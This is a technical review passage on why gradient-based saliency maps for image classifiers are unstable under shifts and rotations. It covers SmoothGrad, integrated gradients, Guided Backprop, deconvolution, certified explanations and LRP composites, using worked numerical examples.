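SmoothGrad and integrated gradients address two different explanations for noisy maps, as Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, describe. SmoothGrad addresses the jumps at the borders of linear regions. With random noise εₖ in the k-th of n copies of the image, its map is

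(1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), with k running from 1 to n.

With many copies, the result approaches the gradient of a blurred version of f, and this gradient changes continuously. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks the slope of the ripple 0.01 sin(1000t) by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image cannot remove a pattern that is the same for every copy. In the stride example, the gradient is (2, 1, 2, 1) whatever the pixel values are, so the average is the same and the correlation after a one-pixel shift is still −1. In the max-pooling example, noise occasionally changes which value in a window is largest, but unless the noise is large compared with the gaps between the values, the 9 nearly always stays larger than the 5 in its window. Removing such patterns requires averaging over shifted images with realignment, as in DAVE, or over shifted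 gradients, as in Smooth Deep Saliency.

Integrated gradients addresses saturation, where a pixel matters but the score is flat near the image. For example, if the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − t), where t is the pixel's value, the gradient at t = 2 is 0, yet raising t from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives the pixel the correct contribution of 1 because it includes the slope along the whole path, which is 1 between t = 0 and t = 1 and 0 between t = 1 and t = 2.

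Averaging along the path also smooths out some switching, but every image on the path has the object in the same position on the grid. For the two-pixel object in the stride example, integrated gradients with a black reference gives the left pixel 2 and the right pixel 1, but gives them 1 and 2 after the object shifts by one pixel. The realigned maps have a correlation of 0.74 over the eight pixels only because both are zero on the black background.

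DeepLift maps can also change when the image is rotated or reflected, although DeepLift too uses a reference image. Crabbé and van der Schaar show five photographs for which the prediction barely changed under a quarter turn or reflection, but the cosine similarity between the realigned DeepLift maps was only 0.66 to 0.72. They chose these photographs as examples of failure.

Kim and colleagues doubt that jumps or saturation are the main cause of noise, and point out that nobody had rigorously verified either explanation. They propose that networks fail to filter out irrelevant parts of the image. To test this, they trained a network on images that all had the same corner covered with random pixels. Its gradient maps still had clearly non-zero values in that corner. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps can be misleading, but a non-zero gradient also means that the score is sensitive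 to those pixels, even if they do not help to identify the class. This sensitivity may be another reason the map changes when an object moves, because background that enters or leaves the frame can affect the map without affecting the prediction.

Tětková and Hansen did not test SmoothGrad, and its combined score in the COSE study does not measure stability alone.

### Why noise certificates do not cover a one-pixel shift

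Some recent methods come with a mathematical guarantee that a map will not change under small perturbations. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for individual pixels. They add noise to an image 100 times, compute a map each time, and mark the pixels with the highest scores as important. If a pixel gets the same label in a large enough share of the noisy copies, they certify that label. The guarantee applies to the label that results from this vote, and it holds with 99.9 percent confidence for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

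R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the required share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With their usual settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10.

This is a very small distance for an image. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and all change by the same amount, a distance of 0.10 allows each to change by about 0.00026, which is a fifteenth of one of the 256 brightness levels. Moving a single white pixel by one place on a black background changes the image by a distance of 2.4. If neighbouring values in a photograph typically differ by 0.05, shifting the photograph by one pixel changes it by a distance of about 19. Covering that distance with the same τ would take noise with a standard deviation of about 29, which would completely hide the image.

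Even a larger radius would not help, because the certificate guarantees invariance, meaning that the map stays the same. When an object moves, the map should move with it, which is equivariance. A map that kept its important pixels in place after a large shift would satisfy the certificate but mark the wrong part of the image.

The certified results also rank Guided Backprop differently from the rotation tests. On a ResNet18, Anani and colleagues could certify almost none of the pixels in input-level maps from gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop, but far more in maps from LRP. LRP maps were also more stable than those from the first three methods under rotation, but Guided Backprop's maps were among the most stable in Tětková and Hansen's test.

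## Guided Backprop and deconvolution

Guided Backprop and deconvolution use the same backward pass as the gradient except at the ReLUs. This difference made their maps much more stable than the gradient's in Tětková and Hansen's test.

### Three backward rules

At each ReLU, let y be the input in the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from the layers above in the backward pass. Each method passes R on if its condition holds, and otherwise passes zero:

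- Gradient: y > 0
- Deconvolution: R > 0
- Guided Backprop: y > 0 and R > 0

Zeiler and Fergus chose the condition for deconvolution because feature maps have no negative values after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of them should have none either. Springenberg and colleagues combined this condition with the gradient's condition to block negative signals, which belong to units that lower the score.

An example image has two pixels, (3, 1), and is the input to a layer with four units. The first two units compute the first and second pixel values, and the other two compute their negatives.

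| Unit | y | R | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signals then pass through the units' weights to the pixels. Unit 3 has a weight of −1 on the first pixel, so its signal of 0.8 contributes −0.8 there. The map is (0.5, −0.4) for the gradient, (−0.3, 0) for deconvolution and (0.5, 0) for Guided Backprop.

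The Guided Backprop map is the most similar to the image, and the rule makes this likely. A unit contributes only if both its filter's response to the image and its signal are positive, so every contribution points at least partly in the direction of the image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) measures this "input alignment" as the cosine similarity between map and image. In the example, it is 0.95 for Guided Backprop, 0.54 for the gradient and −0.95 for deconvolution.

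### Why Guided Backprop returns the image

With many filters, the similarity becomes much closer. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* for a network with one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a dense layer that computes the class scores. All weights are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero.

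Consider one patch of the image, written as a list of pixel values p with length ‖p‖. Each filter w contributes itself to the map, multiplied by its backward signal, which here is simply a weight of the dense layer. Since that weight is independent of the filter, the average contribution is the average signal times the average filter, counting blocked signals and blocked filters as zero. For weights with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are:

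| Method | Average signal | Average filter | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.40 p/‖p‖ | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.40 | 0.40 p/‖p‖ | 0.16 p/‖p‖ |

For deconvolution, the average filter is zero because random filters point in all directions equally often. The gradient and Guided Backprop keep only the filters that respond positively to the patch. The sideways parts of those filters cancel out, leaving the direction of the patch. But the gradient multiplies the filters by positive and negative signals equally often, so the patch cancels out too. Guided Backprop is the only one of the three methods that preserves the patch, because its average filter and average signal are both nonzero.

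Its map is therefore approximately the sum of all the patches, each divided by its length and put back in its place. If all patches had the same length, as Nie and colleagues assume, this sum would be proportional to the image. In real photographs, patches differ in length. The patches (30, 40) and (3, 4), for example, both become (0.6, 0.8), so dark areas come out as strongly as bright ones. The result is still a recognisable copy of the photograph, with its local brightness evened out.

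Nie and colleagues prove that gradient and deconvolution maps approach random noise. The noise in the gradient map still contains a trace of the image in the correlations between pixels, but the trace is too weak to see.

The copy becomes clearer with more filters, because the average contribution grows in proportion to the number of filters while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. Small filters also help, because they read fewer pixel values and so leave fewer directions for noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. By the same formula, a dense layer that reads all 150,528 values of a photograph would need more than 5,000 times as many units.

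Their tests fit this estimate. With a convolutional layer of 256 random filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, Guided Backprop produced a recognisable image of a cat, while the gradient and deconvolution produced noise. All three produced noise when a dense layer with 4,096 units replaced the convolutional layer. Even on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, a dense layer with 70,000 units gave a less clear Guided Backprop map than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

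Zheng and colleagues prove a similar result for random filters that are equally likely to point in every direction, whether or not their weights are normally distributed. Their theorem also covers RectGrad and one form of LRP. RectGrad, a method by Kim and colleagues, passes a signal back only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues had argued that RectGrad avoids image recovery because this product is not normally distributed and the threshold varies by layer. The theorem weakens the first part of that argument, although it also concerns random weights, not trained ones.

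### What max-pooling adds to deconvolution

Deconvolution also recovers much of the image if the network has max-pooling. After a ReLU, the values in a pooling window are positive or zero, so the largest usually belongs to an active unit. Max-pooling sends the backward signal to that unit, which has nearly the same effect as the condition y > 0 that deconvolution lacks. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the deconvolution map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the gradient map was still noise.

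The substitute makes two kinds of error. If every unit in a window is inactive, one of them still receives the signal, and deconvolution passes it on. If several units are active, only the largest receives the signal. Adding filters does not remove these errors, and Nie and colleagues suggest that the errors may cause the texture-like artefacts in deconvolution maps.

Having seen how much deconvolution depends on max-pooling, Springenberg and colleagues trained a network without it. Deconvolution produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers, whereas Guided Backprop worked well. They suggest that the pattern of active ReLUs gives Guided Backprop the information about the image that deconvolution gets from max-pooling.

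### Trained networks and changes of class

In a trained network, Guided Backprop recovers only part of the image. Trained filters no longer point in all directions, so some patches activate none of them and disappear from the map. In the first layer, these are mostly patches without edges, and later layers remove further patterns. Nie and colleagues compared the maps with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts the value of each pixel's left-hand neighbour from its own. The two looked similar, but Guided Backprop also removed some of the background.

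To find out which layers do this filtering, they gave a VGG16 its trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. As they extended the trained part through the convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Training the dense layers as well made almost no difference, although those layers distinguish between the classes. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) also found that the later layers of a ResNet50 have little influence on either method's maps.

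The choice of class also has little effect on Guided Backprop and deconvolution maps. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backprop or deconvolution, in both a trained and an untrained VGG16. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two hardly changed.

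They attribute this to the first dense layer of VGG16, where the weights leading into two of the units had nearly the same distribution. They infer that every unit in the layer passes back almost the same map, so adding these maps with positive weights gives that map again, whatever the class. Two units are weak evidence, and similar weight distributions do not guarantee similar maps, but the tests with changed classes support the conclusion.

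Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. They kept the active ReLUs and the winning max-pooling positions from a photograph, but started the backward pass from a random unit or a random mixture of units. The maps barely changed, especially when the pass started from deep layers. Unlike Nie and colleagues, they found this for the gradient as well. They compared a few maps by eye, so the finer detail may have changed while the bright areas stayed in place.

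### Why a copy of the image is stable

If a map is nearly a filtered copy of the image, it moves when the image moves, whatever the classifier does. Nie and colleagues did not test shifts or rotations, but their random network implies this behaviour for shifts. Its dense layer has separate random weights for every position, so shifting the photograph changes the class scores arbitrarily. The shift also changes the random signals reaching each patch, so the gradient maps would be unrelated even after realignment. Guided Backprop averages out those signals and leaves the patch, so its map shifts with the photograph even though the network is untrained and its predictions are unstable.

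Such a copy can also hide a change in what the network uses. If the network relied on a bird's head in the upright image but on the branch in the rotated one, Guided Backprop might outline both the head and the branch in each image.

Image recovery could therefore explain much of Guided Backprop's stability under geometric changes on ImageNet. Tětková and Hansen mention the theory too, but only to explain why Guided Backprop and deconvolution scored poorly on faithfulness. Some instability should remain in a trained network, because a rotation can change which patches activate the filters.

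The results on barley grains fit this explanation less well. For skinned grains, Tětková and colleagues measured an S for Guided Backprop of 0.90 to 0.94 under photometric changes but 0.45 to 0.56 under geometric ones. A simple edge filter would probably be more stable under geometric changes. Their small network may have had too few filters to average out the noise, or interpolation may do more damage to the faint texture of a grain. Running the rotation test on an untrained ResNet50 would show how much of the stability on ImageNet comes from image recovery alone. Testing an edge filter on the same photographs would show how much correlation a map that only copies the image's edges loses through rotation and realignment.

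### Why deconvolution is stable only under colour changes

Deconvolution's S was about 1 under photometric changes but only about 0.44 under geometric ones. A likely reason is that part of its map stays fixed to the pixel grid. This part correctly stays in place when the photograph is recoloured, but it also stays there when the object moves.

These scores come from ResNet50, whose structure makes such a fixed part unavoidable. The network has only one max-pooling layer, right after the first convolution. In all the layers above it, the deconvolution rule uses no information from the forward pass. For a given class, the backward signal that reaches the max-pooling layer is therefore the same for every photograph. The photograph affects the map only through the position of the maximum in each pooling window.

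This fixed signal is probably uneven, because it has passed backward through several strided layers, which leave grid patterns. Nie and colleagues saw grid-like textures in maps from a ResNet50 but not in those from VGG16. They suspected that the skip connections caused the textures, but left the question open.

In a small example, the image is a row of eight pixels, (2, 9, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1), pooled in windows of two, and the fixed signal for the four windows is (1, 3, 1, 3). Each window passes its signal to its larger pixel, so the map is (0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0). Halving the brightness doesn't change which pixel is larger in each window, so the map stays the same. If the image instead shifts two places to the right with wrap-around, the larger pixels move with it but receive different signals. The brightest pixel now gets 3 instead of 1, and the realigned maps have a correlation of only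 0.33. After a shift of four places, the signals match again and the correlation is 1.

Real colour changes should also leave most winning positions unchanged. Brightening a photograph raises a filter's response by roughly the same amount at neighbouring positions, so the same position usually still has the largest response. The winning positions also carry a lot of information about the image, which would explain why deconvolution maps look like the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct images, and those given the winning positions made errors 36 percent smaller than those given the pattern of active ReLUs.

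Their segmentation test also suggests that deconvolution maps contain little information about where the object is. They used saliency maps from AlexNet, an older convolutional network with several max-pooling layers, to separate objects from the background. The average overlap with the true outline was 57 percent for the gradient, 56 percent for their version of Guided Backprop and 48 percent for deconvolution. Using a fixed blob instead of a saliency map gave 46 percent.

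The backward rule implies that ResNet50 has a fixed signal, but the claim that this signal causes the low scores is an inference, which could be tested by shifting photographs by whole pixels. The first convolution and the max-pooling layer both have a stride of 2, so a shift of 4, 8 or 12 pixels moves the winning positions exactly with the object, except near the edges of the frame. Whole-pixel shifts also need no interpolation, so any loss of correlation at these shifts must come from the fixed signal. If the correlation is about as low at 4 pixels as at 3 or 5, the fixed signal is the main cause of the instability under translation. If the correlation returns to nearly 1 at 4 pixels, the cause lies in the first two layers.

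## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its composites

Guided Backprop blocks negative signals, whereas LRP divides the class score among the inputs of each layer. LRP's backward rules differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions to a unit, and the choice of rule has a large effect. Under rotation, the three LRP composites in Tětková and Hansen's test had S scores between 0.48 and 0.80 on the same network.

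### Relevance conservation

LRP distributes a quantity called relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in shares that add up to 1, so every layer has the same total. If the class score for a bird species is 12, the pixel scores add up to about 12.

Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this conservation is only approximate in practice. Bias terms absorb some of the relevance, and some rules are designed to discard a little.

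Conservation fixes the total relevance but not the individual shares. Shares of 3, 1 and −3 add up to 1, and so do shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A method can therefore conserve relevance exactly and still produce very unstable maps.

### The backward rules

Let R be a unit's relevance and n the number of its inputs. Input i has value xᵢ and weight wᵢ, and its contribution is zᵢ = xᵢwᵢ. A superscript + or − keeps only the positive or negative part of a number, and every sum runs over the unit's inputs.

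| Rule | Relevance that input i receives |
|---|---|
| Basic | R · zᵢ / Σz |
| Epsilon | R · zᵢ / (Σz + ε · sign(Σz)) |
| Alpha-beta | R · (α zᵢ⁺/Σz⁺ − β zᵢ⁻/Σz⁻), with α − β = 1 |
| Gamma | R · (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / Σ(z + γz⁺) |
| Flat | R / n |
| Box | R · bᵢ / Σb, with bᵢ = xᵢwᵢ − l·wᵢ⁺ − h·wᵢ⁻ |

The box rule applies only to the first layer, and its parameters l and h are the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 is the z⁺ rule, or plus rule, which passes relevance back only through positive contributions.

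Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and three inputs that contribute +3, +1 and −3. The image then changes slightly, and the third contribution becomes −3.5.

| Rule | Before (3, 1, −3) | After (3, 1, −3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε near zero | 3, 1, −3 | 6, 2, −7 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.875, 0.625, −1.5 | 2.5, 0.83, −2.33 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 1.5, 0.5, −1 | 1.5, 0.5, −1 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

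When the negative contribution changes from −3 to −3.5, the sum of the contributions falls from 1 to 0.5. The epsilon rule divides by this sum, so the first two scores double. The gamma rule first increases the positive contributions by a quarter, so its divisor falls only from 2 to 1.5 and the same scores rise by a third. The alpha-beta rule divides positive contributions by the positive total and negative ones by the negative total. The only negative input therefore gets the whole negative share in both cases.

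A larger ε makes the scores change less but discards relevance. With ε = 1, the scores go from (1.5, 0.5, −1.5) to (2, 0.67, −2.33), and they add up to only 0.5 before the change and 0.33 after it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 and notes that this damps the relevance passing through units with small sums.

A small rotation brings some units closer to cancellation and moves others away from it, so their scores change by different factors and the pattern of the map changes. Suppose a pixel gets a score of 3 from one unit and −2.5 from another, for a total of 0.5. If the first unit's scores double and the second unit's stay the same, the total rises to 3.5, which is seven times as high, while a pixel connected only to the second unit keeps its score. If all units' scores changed by the same factor, the map's Pearson correlation with the original would still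 be 1.

### What happens as a unit switches off

The example holds the unit's relevance at 1, but in a network the relevance usually falls along with the unit's output. Samek and colleagues approximate a unit's relevance as its output times a constant. If that constant is 1 and the unit has a ReLU, the first input in the example gets these scores as the third contribution becomes more negative:

| Rule | −3 | −3.5 | −3.9 | −4.1 |
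|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε near zero | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 |

With the epsilon rule, the falling relevance cancels the falling divisor, so the score stays at 3 until the ReLU switches off and then drops to 0. This is the same jump that makes gradients unstable. With the other rules, the score fades to zero before the unit switches off.

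Sixt and colleagues note that in a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, LRP's basic rule gives exactly the same map as input times gradient. The epsilon rule with a tiny ε gives nearly the same map, so an LRP variant that used the epsilon rule in every layer should be about as unstable as input times gradient. All three composites were much more stable, so their other rules must account for most of the improvement.

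The cancellation is exact only if the basic rule applies everywhere. Suppose a unit in the next layer uses the plus rule and gets a contribution of 1 from our unit and 1 from another. If our unit's output halves, its share of the relevance falls only from 1/2 to 1/3. The epsilon rule would then raise the first input's score from 1.5 to 2, although the unit's output has fallen. Mixing rules can therefore bring back some of the rescaling in the first example.

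### Why composites use several rules

Early work on LRP used one rule for the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) shows the drawbacks of this on a photograph of a dog and a cat. The basic rule, applied in every layer of a VGG16, gave very noisy maps. The plus rule gave clean maps, but its map for "tiger cat" highlighted much the same areas as its map for "Bernese mountain dog".

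A composite with the basic or epsilon rule in the dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers avoided both problems. The dense layers separate the classes, and the alpha-beta rule keeps noise from building up in the many layers below. To check this on more images, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the object, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and about 10,000 from another dataset. They report that composites located objects better than a single rule.

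Tětková and Hansen computed their LRP maps with Zennit, a software library. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* gives the make-up of the three composites, which for a ResNet50 is as follows:

| Layer | EpsilonPlusFlat | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | EpsilonGammaBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | Epsilon | Epsilon | Epsilon |
| Average pooling | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Later convolutions | Alpha 1, beta 0 | Alpha 2, beta 1 | Gamma 0.25 |
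| Max-pooling | All to the largest value | All to the largest value | All to the largest value |
| First convolution | Flat | Flat | Box |

ReLUs pass relevance back unchanged. The composites keep the original network's strides and max-pooling, so they can still produce some of the grid patterns that affect gradients.

Two features of ResNet50 need special treatment. The first is batch normalisation, which follows each convolution. Zennit can merge each pair into a single layer, which matters because LRP can give a different map if they stay separate. For example, suppose one layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and the next computes h₁ − h₂, with no ReLU in between. The output is x₁. If both inputs are 1, the plus rule gives all the relevance to h₁, which passes half of it to x₂. Merging the two layers first correctly gives all the relevance to x₁.

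The second feature is the skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Zennit can turn each addition into a separate layer and divide the relevance in proportion to the two terms, as the basic rule does. If the terms are 3 and −2, their sum is 1, so they receive 3 and −2 times the relevance. Even EpsilonPlusFlat can therefore introduce negative relevance in a ResNet50 and lose some stability where the two terms nearly cancel.

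### Explaining the order of the composites

EpsilonPlusFlat was the most stable composite under all three geometric changes, followed by EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat and then EpsilonGammaBox. ResNet50 has only one dense layer, and all three composites apply the same rule to it, so the differences must come from the convolutions.

The first two composites differ only in the rule for the later convolutions. Both rules gave constant shares in the one-unit example, but they create and cancel different amounts of relevance. For each unit of relevance, the plus rule passes on a total of 1, all with the same sign, while the alpha 2, beta 1 rule passes on +2 and −1. After a second layer, the +2 and −1 can grow to +5 and −4. Pixels then get large positive and negative amounts that partly cancel, so a small change in either can noticeably alter the result.

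The alpha 2, beta 1 rule can also give a large negative score to an input with a tiny negative contribution. If the contributions are 3, 1 and −0.01, the third input gets the full negative share of −1. If its contribution rises to +0.01, its score jumps to about 0.005. The epsilon rule would give it about −0.0025 and then +0.0025. This problem should be rare in layers where each unit has hundreds of inputs and the negative contributions have a non-negligible total.

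A gamma of 0.25 allows larger shares. When the contributions to an active ReLU unit without a bias term nearly cancel, the positive shares can add up to almost 5 and the negative ones to almost −4. These totals change with the degree of cancellation, as in the example, whereas those of the alpha-beta rule stay fixed.

Units with negative outputs could cause more trouble. In a ResNet50, the last convolution of each block feeds an addition instead of a ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. If the contributions to one of these outputs are 3, 1 and −5, the gamma rule divides by 3.75 + 1.25 − 5 = 0. Software prevents division by zero, but the scores could still become very large. The effect on the tested maps depends on how the software handles negative outputs.

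These arguments fit the order of the three composites, but they do not prove that the convolution rule is the main cause, because EpsilonGammaBox also differs from the other two in the first layer.

### The first layer

The flat rule uses neither the pixel values nor the weights. In a ResNet50, each unit of the first convolution covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so each of these 147 inputs gets 1/147 of the unit's relevance. The resulting map is blurred, and each pixel has the same score in all three colour channels.

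Such blurring makes a map much less sensitive to small misalignments. Even if the relevance arriving at the first convolution were independent random values with a mean of zero, the flat rule at stride 2 would produce a map that had a correlation of about 0.86 with a copy of itself shifted one pixel sideways. Some of the stability of the two Flat composites may therefore come from lower resolution, as with Grad-CAM.

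Using the flat rule in more layers increases this effect. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared VGG16 maps made with the flat rule in no layers, in the first three convolutional layers, and in all convolutional and pooling layers. The map made without the rule highlighted details such as fur, while the map that used it in all these layers showed only the general region of the animal. They also credit the flat rule with invariance to "translations in the input domain". This probably refers to adding a constant to the pixel values, since the rule does not use those values. It does not mean that the map is unaffected when an object moves.

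The box rule also spreads relevance over the 7 by 7 patch, but unevenly. A pixel's share grows with the distance between its value and the lowest possible value if the weight is positive, or the highest possible value if the weight is negative. Every share is therefore positive or zero.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a unit has weights of 1 and −1 on two pixels with values of 0.8 and 0.3. The box rule gives b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = −0.3 + 1 = 0.7, so the pixels get 53 and 47 percent of the relevance. Darkening both pixels by 0.2 changes these shares to 40 and 60 percent, even though the unit depends only on the difference between the pixels, which is still 0.5. The flat rule would give each pixel half in both cases.

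When an object moves, its pixel values move with it, so the dependence on pixel values should do less harm under geometric changes. But the box rule keeps the texture of the photograph and the filter weights in the saliency map, and interpolation damages such fine detail.

Tětková and Hansen compared whole composites, and no published experiment appears to have measured how much each rule contributes to stability. A direct test would swap the flat and box rules in the first layer and leave the later layers unchanged, which takes a few lines of code in Zennit. If EpsilonGammaBox became nearly as stable as EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat once it used the flat rule, the first layer would explain most of the gap between them.

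### Why later layers can lose their influence

The plus rule's stability may have a serious drawback. Sixt and colleagues proved in 2020 that the more layers use this rule, the less the map depends on relevance from the layers above them.

Each layer's backward rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix in which each column holds the shares that one unit passes to its inputs. With the plus rule, no entry is negative. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 60 percent of its relevance to the first unit below and 40 percent to the second, while the second passes 30 percent to the first unit below and 70 percent to the second. The table shows where the relevance ends up if it all starts in one unit.

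| Layers passed | Start in the first unit | Start in the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 30%, 70% |
| 2 | 48%, 52% | 39%, 61% |
| 4 | 43.3%, 56.7% | 42.5%, 57.5% |

After four layers, the relevance pattern barely depends on the starting point, because the product of the four matrices is close to a rank-one matrix. Every column of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same column, so the matrix turns any relevance vector into a multiple of one fixed pattern.

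Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as the number of layers grows, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. A 1 by 1 convolution never mixes positions, so its columns for different positions are orthogonal, which violates the second condition. Convergence then happens separately at each position. Larger filters overlap, which gradually links the positions. In the last layers of a ResNet50, the feature maps are only 7 by 7, so a few 3 by 3 filters cover most of them.

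Negative shares can prevent this convergence. Suppose each of two units has one positive and one negative input, and the rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 passes (2, −1) from the first unit and (−1, 2) from the second. After two layers, starting in the first unit gives (5, −4) and starting in the second gives (−4, 5), so the two results are further apart. If a rotation accidentally shifts a little relevance from one unit to the other, the resulting difference triples at every layer here, whereas in the plus-rule example it shrinks to 30 percent of its size at every layer. Damping therefore suppresses both accidental changes and information about the predicted class.

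### How Sixt and colleagues tested this

The experiments used 200 images per network on a VGG16, a ResNet50 and a small six-layer network. In the most direct test, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers. They passed both sets back through the network and measured the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. A similarity of 1 means that only the overall size, and possibly the sign, of the original relevance can still affect the map.

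The similarity reached at least 0.99 for most methods that modify the backward pass, including the plus rule, the α2β1 rule, Guided Backprop and deconvolution. The plus rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The basic rule and DeepLift did not converge. The α5β4 rule, which weights negative contributions more strongly, converged less on VGG16 but gave noisier maps.

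DeepLift provides evidence that the negative values matter. Its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues changed the rule to keep the two separate, DeepLift also converged.

They also compared each image's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The structural similarity of the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Randomising the network's weights from the last layer downwards separated the methods into the same two groups. Researchers dispute what such randomisation shows, but the class comparison does not alter the trained weights.

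Composites only partly solved the convergence problem. On VGG16, the relevance did not converge in the dense layers, where the basic rule applied, but it began to converge in the convolutional layers. The dense layers could therefore make a region of the map stronger or weaker but not change which details stood out within it. On ResNet50, which has only one dense layer, the relevance still converged across the whole image. Sixt and colleagues tested composites with alpha 1, beta 0 and with alpha 2, beta 1, but did not test the gamma rule.

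### Stability for a bad reason

If the later layers have little influence on a map, the map will mostly reflect what the early layers detect, such as edges and textures. These detections roughly follow an object when it moves. Like a Guided Backprop map, such a map could therefore move with the object even if the later layers began to rely on a different part of the image, and so hide that change.

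This concern applies to the S scores because they come from a ResNet50, where composites did not prevent the convergence. It also predicts much the same order of stability as the arithmetic of single units does. EpsilonPlusFlat, which uses the rule that converges fastest, was the most stable composite. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, which allows some negative shares, came second. EpsilonGammaBox came last, and it treats negative contributions most like the basic rule, which does not converge. The scores cannot show whether EpsilonPlusFlat is stable because it ignores meaningless switching of ReLUs or because it ignores what the later layers do.

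Repeating the rotation test after randomising the last block of the ResNet50 would help distinguish between these explanations. If the maps from the altered network followed the object just as well, their stability would depend little on what that block had learned. Convergence does not make the maps copies of the image, though, because the early layers have learned which patterns are useful, and their activity still affects how the plus rule divides the relevance.

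### Choosing gamma

Researchers have recommended different composites. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, call EpsilonGammaBox a best-practice set of rules. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) uses the same term for a combination of the epsilon, plus and flat rules, partly because it counters shattered gradients. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the gamma rule as the usual choice for lower layers, where maps should be smooth, and either gamma or epsilon as the usual choice for higher ones.

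The recommendation to use the gamma rule is incomplete without a value for γ, because the rule equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the plus rule as γ grows. Tětková and Hansen's test used 0.25, which is Zennit's default, while *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) used 100 and 1,000. At γ = 100, the unit in the first example passes on 0.756, 0.252 and −0.007, and these shares barely change when the third contribution goes from −3 to −3.5.

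Binder and colleagues explain that a small γ can leave the divisor close to zero. Their mathematical guarantee for the gamma rule holds only if γ is greater than 1 and the negative contributions total less than √γ times the positive ones. For example, if the negative total is three times the positive total, γ must be above 9. The guarantee therefore does not cover EpsilonGammaBox at its default setting.

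A supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* shows that too small a γ also makes maps less faithful for two convolutional networks and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. In one transformer example, a γ of 10 is too low and 1,000 is appropriate. Such large values should make the maps more stable, but they also bring the gamma rule close to the plus rule and its convergence problem. Measuring stability and the influence of the later layers over a range of γ would show whether an intermediate value avoids both problems.

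### Rules for transformers

The rules so far assume that a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. In a transformer, attention computes its weights from the image and multiplies them by values that also depend on the image. LRP therefore needs a rule for dividing the relevance of a product between its two factors.

AttnLRP, the method that was more stable than gradients under small perturbations, has rules for these operations. LXT's *Drop-in replacements*, the documentation of a software library for LRP on transformers, describes the main ones:

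- When two computed values are multiplied together, each gets half of the relevance.
- For a product of two matrices, the epsilon rule first divides the relevance among the terms of each sum, and each term's share is then split equally between its two factors.
- For the softmax that produces the attention weights, the rule uses a linear approximation with a bias term.
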